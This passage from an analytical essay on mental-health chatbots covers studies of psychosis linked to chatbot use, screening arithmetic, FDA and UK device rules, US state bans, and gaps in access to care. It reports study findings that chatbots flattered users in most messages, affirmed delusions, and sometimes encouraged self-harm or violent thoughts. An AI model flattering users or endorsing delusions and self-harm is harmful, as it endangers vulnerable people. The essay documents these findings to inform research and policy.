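Seventeen of the 28 harmed patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis who used chatbots harmlessly, for things like recipes. A rule excluding people with past psychosis would therefore have missed most of the harmed group. A broader rule excluding anyone who had previously taken psychiatric medication would have excluded 25 of the 28, but also 16 of the 17 who used chatbots harmlessly.

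The true number of cases is probably higher, because Bergson and colleagues could find only those that clinicians had written down. Clinicians may also ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, which would exaggerate the share of first episodes. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013 percent fits OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but neither figure supports the other, because theirs measures harm recorded in patients' notes over three years and OpenAI's measures signs of illness in a week's messages.

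A similar search in Denmark covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 who seemed to have been harmed by using chatbots, most often through worsened delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Some other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms. Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says it doesn't prove that chatbots caused the harm, but he considers them risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

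*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5 percent the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

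These percentages don't apply to ordinary users. Moore and colleagues recruited people who said they had been harmed and dropped logs that showed no delusions. They had no logs from unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much. When the researchers could identify the model, most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

### Bipolar disorder and youth

Experts disagree about whether a diagnosis should be enough to restrict someone's access to chatbots. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, Kleinman would restrict chatbots for people with psychotic disorders and restrict or carefully control them for young and elderly people. Holly Dubois, another contributor, calls it a fallacy to assume that someone with bipolar disorder always has impaired judgment. She also points out that more than half of American counties have no psychiatrist. Because mania comes in episodes,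 Dubois has the better argument about people who are well, but Kleinman's caution makes more sense during an episode.

There is little published evidence on whether generative chatbots help or harm minors, and Therabot's trial included only adults. Teenagers' dependence on adults and their difficulty judging what they read might justify a minimum age of 18, but this limit would do little about psychosis. Psychosis most often begins between 18 and 21, according to Gavin in *AI and psychosis*, and the youngest of the 28 Vanderbilt patients was 17.

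### What a screening questionnaire would catch

Suppose a therapy app has one million users, 3 percent of whom are vulnerable to serious harm. Every user fills in a questionnaire that flags 80 percent of vulnerable users (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the others (its specificity). These figures are invented, but few short questionnaires would do much better.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
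|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable** | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| **Not vulnerable** | 97,000 | 873,000 | 970,000 |
| **Total** | 121,000 | 879,000 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged people who are truly at risk is

24,000 / 121,000 ≈ 20 percent.

If the app turns away everyone it flags, four of every five people it refuses will not be vulnerable, and it will still admit 6,000 people who are. Most of the refusals are mistaken because people who aren't vulnerable far outnumber those who are.

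A second check would help. Suppose clinicians interview everyone the questionnaire flagged, correctly identify 90 percent of the vulnerable people and clear 95 percent of the others. That would leave 21,600 vulnerable people and 4,850 false alarms, so about four in five of those still flagged would be vulnerable. But 121,000 interviews of 15 minutes each would take about 30,000 hours. A clinic that already interviews its patients can add this check far more easily than an open app can.

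Both calculations assume honest answers. Someone who wants to use the app can learn which answers get people refused.

### People who use chatbots anyway

People excluded from a trial can still use the treatment outside it. Simonsson, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal associations of naturalistic psychedelic use with psychotic and manic symptoms*, surveyed Americans twice, two months apart. Of the 12,345 who answered both times, 505 had taken a psychedelic in between, including people with schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder. Psychotic symptoms rose by about a third of a standard deviation more in users than in non-users.

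It is unclear whether a legal setting protects people. The increase appeared only among people who took the drugs illegally, but 97 percent had done so, and the other 15 or so are far too few for a comparison.

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had a recent mental health problem and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Just over half had suicidal thoughts in the past year. This group reported about the same benefits as the others but more reliance on the chatbot (d = 0.47) and more experiences that felt harmful or destabilizing (d = 0.42).

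The researchers also asked whether a chatbot had ever normalized harmful behavior, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Forty-four percent of people without active suicidal thoughts reported at least one of these, as did 67 percent of those with such thoughts and 19 of the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital that year. More frequent users weren't more likely to report one, so a session limit might not have protected them.

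The survey can't show that chatbots made anyone worse. People in greater distress may raise harder subjects and get worse replies as a result, or they may remember bad replies more clearly. Only 3 percent of all participants said their conversations were often harmful.

The most common reason these people gave for using chatbots, cited by 62 percent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Lack of access to care mattered less, as about 71 percent were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, though 31 percent said professional help cost too much. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

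### Refusing, adapting or routing to people

Refusing vulnerable users does little good if they open ChatGPT instead. Refusal makes more sense for a short period, when someone else is already looking after the person. A case report on substance-induced mania suggests a "digital safety care plan", in which a patient and care team agree to restrict chatbot access during an acute psychotic illness.

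Adapting the chatbot's replies is a better default than excluding people, mainly because mistakes do less harm. In the screening example, the 97,000 people flagged by mistake would still get a chatbot, but one that asked about sleep and was slower to endorse unusual beliefs. Many might not mind, since Varadarajan's participants rated honesty about uncertainty and respectful disagreement as more important than warmth. Replies can also change as a person's condition changes, which would have mattered for the woman in Pierre's case.

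It isn't clear that models can reliably adapt their replies to users with delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current models write the next reply in conversations from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The models still showed behavior typical of those spirals. Nobody has tested whether adapted replies reduce psychosis or hospital admissions.

Connecting users to a person is essential when their lives may be in danger, but those at greatest risk may be the least willing to accept it. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to someone considering suicide. Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or brought in a person. Those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference between these and replies that kept the conversation going. Across all participants, 22 percent ranked immediate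 connection to a person first and 25 percent ranked it last.

Whom a chatbot suggests contacting may affect whether people reach out. People whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help were no more likely to report contacting a professional, but those whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. This is a correlation, and people with supportive friends may have prompted the suggestion by mentioning them. It would be easy to test, though, by having a chatbot ask users who feels safe to talk to and offer to help write the first message.

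## Regulation, cost and who goes without help

If a company says which illness its chatbot treats and who shouldn't use it, American law will usually class the chatbot as a medical device. A company that promises only to help people feel calmer can usually avoid this, even if many of its users are ill. Makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, which anyone can use, avoid it in the same way. The companies that define their products most carefully therefore face the heaviest requirements.

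### How the law sorts products

The FDA treats software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation to the agency's advisers, gave three examples:

| Product | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| An app with daily motivational tips for reducing stress | Not a medical device |
| An app that offers people diagnosed with anxiety a coping "Skill of the Day" | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules |
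| An app that delivers behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside supervised outpatient care | The FDA regulates it |

The wording of a claim can decide the matter. The FDA's guidance on wellness products, revised in January 2026, covers claims about managing stress but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*

Whether a chatbot needs FDA review can depend on what its maker claims it does. A company needs review if it says its chatbot treats mild to moderate depression in adults and is unsuitable for people with mania or psychosis. For similar products that don't use AI, the FDA requires validated software, an analysis of hazards, labeling and well-controlled trials, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A company that says the same chatbot helps users "find balance"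 needs none of this, although the same people may download it for the same reasons.

A rule that requires more proof for stronger claims is reasonable but has a weakness. The danger to users depends on who they are and what they discuss, and the maker's claim doesn't control either. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, told the FDA's advisers that vulnerable people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so wellness tools and medical devices overlap.

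Ash shows how wellness and medicine can overlap. At the same meeting, Hull of Slingshot AI described the app as support for stress and relationship problems, and asked the advisers to affirm that such products are low risk. When Torous asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medicine, Hull said the company repeatedly tells users that Ash can't diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care. But participants in Hull's study of Ash had moderately severe depression on average when they started, and only a quarter were in therapy.

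The burden on a regulated product continues after approval. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes so that each one doesn't need a new review. Guerrieri questioned how specific such a plan can be for generative AI, since a company may not know how a new model will behave. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's model without asking the FDA.

### Why Woebot's app closed

In April 2025, Woebot Health told users by email that it would retire its app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Four years earlier, the FDA had given a breakthrough designation to WB001, the company's program for postpartum depression. This designation gives a company faster and closer contact with the agency, but doesn't authorize it to sell the product.

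Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the chatbot's shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*).

Darcy's account of Woebot's closure is plausible, even though a founder has an interest in blaming regulators for a failed business and the FDA didn't order the app off the market. The app had been available without a prescription since 2017, but a company that wanted to sell an authorized treatment would have had to pay for trials and review while competing with free general assistants. When Woebot closed, its users lost a chatbot whose scripted messages clinicians could read in advance, while ChatGPT remained available.

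According to Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, Joe Braidwood closed another therapy app, Yara AI, after deciding that it was too dangerous. A closure is therefore not always a sign of excessive regulation.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on the widely available AI tools people were already using, so the committee spent the day on products that hardly anyone could get yet.

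The discussion centered on a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The FDA then asked about selling it over the counter and giving it to younger patients.

| Proposed use | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| By prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access and shorten waits, but needs strong safeguards |
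| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Much riskier, because AI can't yet reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions | The riskiest use |
| For patients aged 21 or younger | Large trials and continuous clinician oversight if prescribed, and strong discomfort with over-the-counter sale |

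For the prescription version, the committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, such as a metabolic disorder. Patient and clinician would also agree in advance what to do if the symptoms got worse. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also lists an emergency button, warnings about overuse and reports to the prescriber on how the patient uses the device.

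The committee considered waitlists a poor comparison for trials of such devices. It wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and companies to count the dangerous situations their software missed. Therabot's trial would have fallen short of these standards because it used a waitlist and excluded too many people. Limbic's trial compared its chatbot with a workbook, which was the stronger kind of comparison the committee wanted, but found no benefit from the chatbot.

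Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that companies might use FDA authorization to defend themselves against compensation claims from people who had been harmed.

The committee only advises the FDA. As of September 2026, the agency's list of AI devices contained 1,614 authorizations, and Moen found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. More limited software can be authorized for serious illness. In July 2026, the FDA cleared Motivista, which isn't a conversational AI, for certain symptoms of schizophrenia alongside a clinician's care.

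The FDA took two public steps after the committee met, both in August 2026, though Moen also writes that it took none. It let two mental health companies into a pilot that doesn't require authorization first, and it published a discussion paper on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). By early November, the agency had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

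### AI therapy by telephone

The pilot, called TEMPO, lets selected companies offer devices to patients through a Medicare payment program before the FDA has authorized them. In return, the companies must collect data on how patients do. In Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026), Wright said the usual route to clearance is "just not built for software" and called the pilot a possible middle ground between clearance and the app stores.

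MedTech Dive reports that Limbic and SonderMind joined in August. SonderMind's app supplements therapy or medication, and the company excludes people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Limbic's service, Unpacked, is closer to a substitute for a therapist. Patients with depression or anxiety have 20-minute CBT sessions by phone with an AI voice agent, and don't need a smartphone.

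Licensed clinicians employed by Limbic review Unpacked sessions, receive safety alerts immediately and can take over treatment, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80. Unpacked is a clear example of clinical use because it has an indication, exclusions, a schedule and supervision.

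The clinicians are needed because automated risk detection makes mistakes. Limbic reported an F1 score of 0.69 for its detector of suicidal thoughts and other dangers. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A detector that caught 69 percent of real cases and was right in 69 percent of its alerts would score 0.69.

The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their intended uses. This contradicts Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, which takes Limbic's selection to mean that the agency found the clinical evidence sufficient for the market.

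The pilot may not settle that either. If Limbic only tracks how its patients do, it will have no comparison group, and neither did the Ash study. Medicare could get a much better answer by randomly assigning some patients to Unpacked and others to a workbook, with the same clinicians treating both groups.

### A medical certificate in Britain

Britain also decides whether software is a medical device mainly from its intended purpose. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, can generally declare that their own products meet the rules. An outside body has to assess products in Class IIa and above before they are sold.

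Limbic says it was the first company to have a mental health AI certified in Class IIa. Certification let it offer a chatbot in Britain as an independently assessed medical device when no generative chatbot for mental health had that status in the United States. This doesn't mean that every Limbic product is certified or that patients recover faster with one. British rules have the same gap as American ones, because a general assistant with no medical purpose isn't a medical device, whatever its users discuss.

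### What the state bans forbid

In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws counted as bans differ greatly. The table draws on *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on the website of a mental health app.

| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Largest penalty per violation |
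|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois (2025)** | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk with clients therapeutically | Anyone who offers therapy, and licensed clinicians | $10,000 |
| **Nevada (2025)** | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor, and offering AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care | AI providers, clinicians and schools | $15,000 |
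| **Tennessee (2026)** | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Anyone who advertises it that way | $5,000 |

Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026. Both laws apply to companies that offer AI therapy and to clinicians who let AI make therapeutic decisions or set treatment plans.

Whether these laws apply to ChatGPT depends on how courts interpret them. OpenAI would probably argue in Illinois or Rhode Island that it offers a general assistant, not therapy. That argument would be stronger in Nevada, where the law's phrase "specifically programmed" singles out products designed for mental health. All three laws in the table could apply to a general assistant if its maker advertised it as a therapist. They do much less to address cases where a user starts describing a panic attack to an assistant that wasn't advertised that way.

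The Illinois law also seems to restrict the supervised use that many critics of open access support. If clinicians may not let AI talk with clients therapeutically, they probably couldn't offer a service like Unpacked, even though they would review every patient's progress. The same patients could still talk to ChatGPT with nobody reviewing anything. A state could protect patients and avoid this result by forbidding AI therapy only where no clinician is responsible for it.

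Utah instead chose in 2025 to permit mental health chatbots, but their makers must disclose that the chatbots aren't human and may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. A company that files a safety policy also gets a legal defense. California nearly joined the stricter states with a bill that, according to Moen, was vetoed. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that the bill's author wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy.

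Companion chatbot laws, including the reminder rules in California and New York, are more likely to cover general assistants. Twelve states have passed such laws, but they differ in which products they cover (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies want safety rules to exempt some of their main products. If they succeed, small therapy apps could face most of the rules while the most widely used chatbots face few.

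### Who goes without treatment

Nearly 58 million American adults have a mental illness, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*. Insel's figure of 13.4 percent of adults in outpatient therapy comes to about 36 million people. Even if every one of them had a mental illness, that would leave

58 million − 36 million = 22 million

people with an illness and no therapy. The true number is probably higher, because some people in therapy have no diagnosis. But the 22 million aren't all untreated, since some take medication, and others don't want therapy.

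The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, reports that even people with good insurance in well-served areas can wait weeks or months for a first appointment (PHTI, 2025). Rural and low-income patients may not get one at all.

Software could reduce the cost of treating some of these people. Caroline Pearson of PHTI told the FDA's advisers that self-guided digital tools work for people with untreated mild to moderate depression or anxiety, and generally save money. Programs that combine software with human care also work, but raise total spending. Torous questioned how many of the underlying studies had used waitlists, and Pearson agreed the concern was fair. Most of the tools weren't generative chatbots, so the savings may not carry over to chatbots.

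Bradley Karlin, a federal health research official who spoke at the same meeting, said insurers tend to cover digital therapeutics that the FDA has cleared, but not yet stand-alone conversational products. Completing the FDA's review costs a company money, but it may also bring in paying customers. Without coverage, a patient who can't afford a therapist has to pay for a therapy app or use something free, and the free version of ChatGPT is an obvious choice.

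However, many people who confide in general assistants also receive care. In Varadarajan's survey, about 29 percent were neither in therapy nor on psychiatric medication. The others may still lack help at night or between appointments, but they would still have some treatment if they lost access to their chatbot. People without any treatment have more to lose from a restriction, and laws seldom distinguish between the two groups.

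### Whether chatbots replace care or lead to it

A chatbot could make someone feel well enough to put off seeing a doctor who would have recognized a serious illness. It could also help a person describe a problem for the first time and then seek treatment. No published trial seems to have measured which effect is larger for general-purpose chatbots.

The best examples of chatbots leading to care come from products that health services use to admit patients. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that its intake chatbot, Limbic Access, shortened waits by five days and increased referrals from ethnic minority groups. Both findings are from the company's own summaries of its research. Limbic Access is also designed to get people into treatment, with a clinic ready to receive them, whereas ChatGPT can suggest a therapist but usually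 can't book one.

The evidence on general assistants is only correlational. Varadarajan, for example, found no link between a chatbot suggesting professional help and the user contacting a professional. Therapy use has risen nationally since the pandemic, so chatbots haven't caused an overall decline, but it might have risen faster without them.

OpenAI could run a randomized trial to test whether a chatbot can lead people to care. It could offer half of its distressed adult users help finding an affordable clinician, then ask all of them three months later whether they had started treatment. To test whether chatbot use displaces care, researchers would need people on a waiting list to agree to use ChatGPT or avoid it, and would then compare how many in each group took up their appointments.

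Researchers could use the state laws to study restrictions on purpose-built products more cheaply. They could compare therapy appointments, emergency visits and use of general assistants in Illinois and neighboring states before and after August 2025. If ChatGPT use rose but appointments did not, that would suggest that people had switched products instead of finding a clinician.

### Restricting only the purpose-built products

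Suppose a state bans a therapy app with 1,000 users, but leaves general assistants alone. With invented numbers, the app would have helped 80 of them and seriously harmed 2. A general assistant would help 60 and harm 4, while treatment by clinicians would help 250 and harm 1. If everyone who loses the app either finds a clinician or switches to a general assistant, the results are:

| | People helped | People seriously harmed |
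|---|---|---|
| No ban | 80 | 2 |
| 50 find a clinician | 70 | 4 |
| 200 find a clinician | 98 | 3 |
| 700 find a clinician | 193 | 2 |

The ban helps more people than the app did once a share *x* of users finds a clinician, where

250*x* + 60(1 − *x*) = 80

and *x* is about 11 percent. But harm stays higher than before until two-thirds of the users find one. Between these points, the ban helps more people and harms more people at the same time.

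The table is too favorable to the ban if clinics are already full. In that case, a former app user who gets an appointment takes it from someone else on the waiting list, so the number of people in therapy doesn't rise unless somebody also trains or pays for more therapists.

The result reverses if the app is worse than the general assistant. If the app helped 60 people and harmed 4, and the assistant would help 80 and harm 2, banning the app would be an improvement even if nobody found a clinician. Some therapy apps may well be that bad, given how poorly many did in the test of 29 chatbots. But a state can identify them only by testing individual products, and banning the whole category would remove the good ones too.
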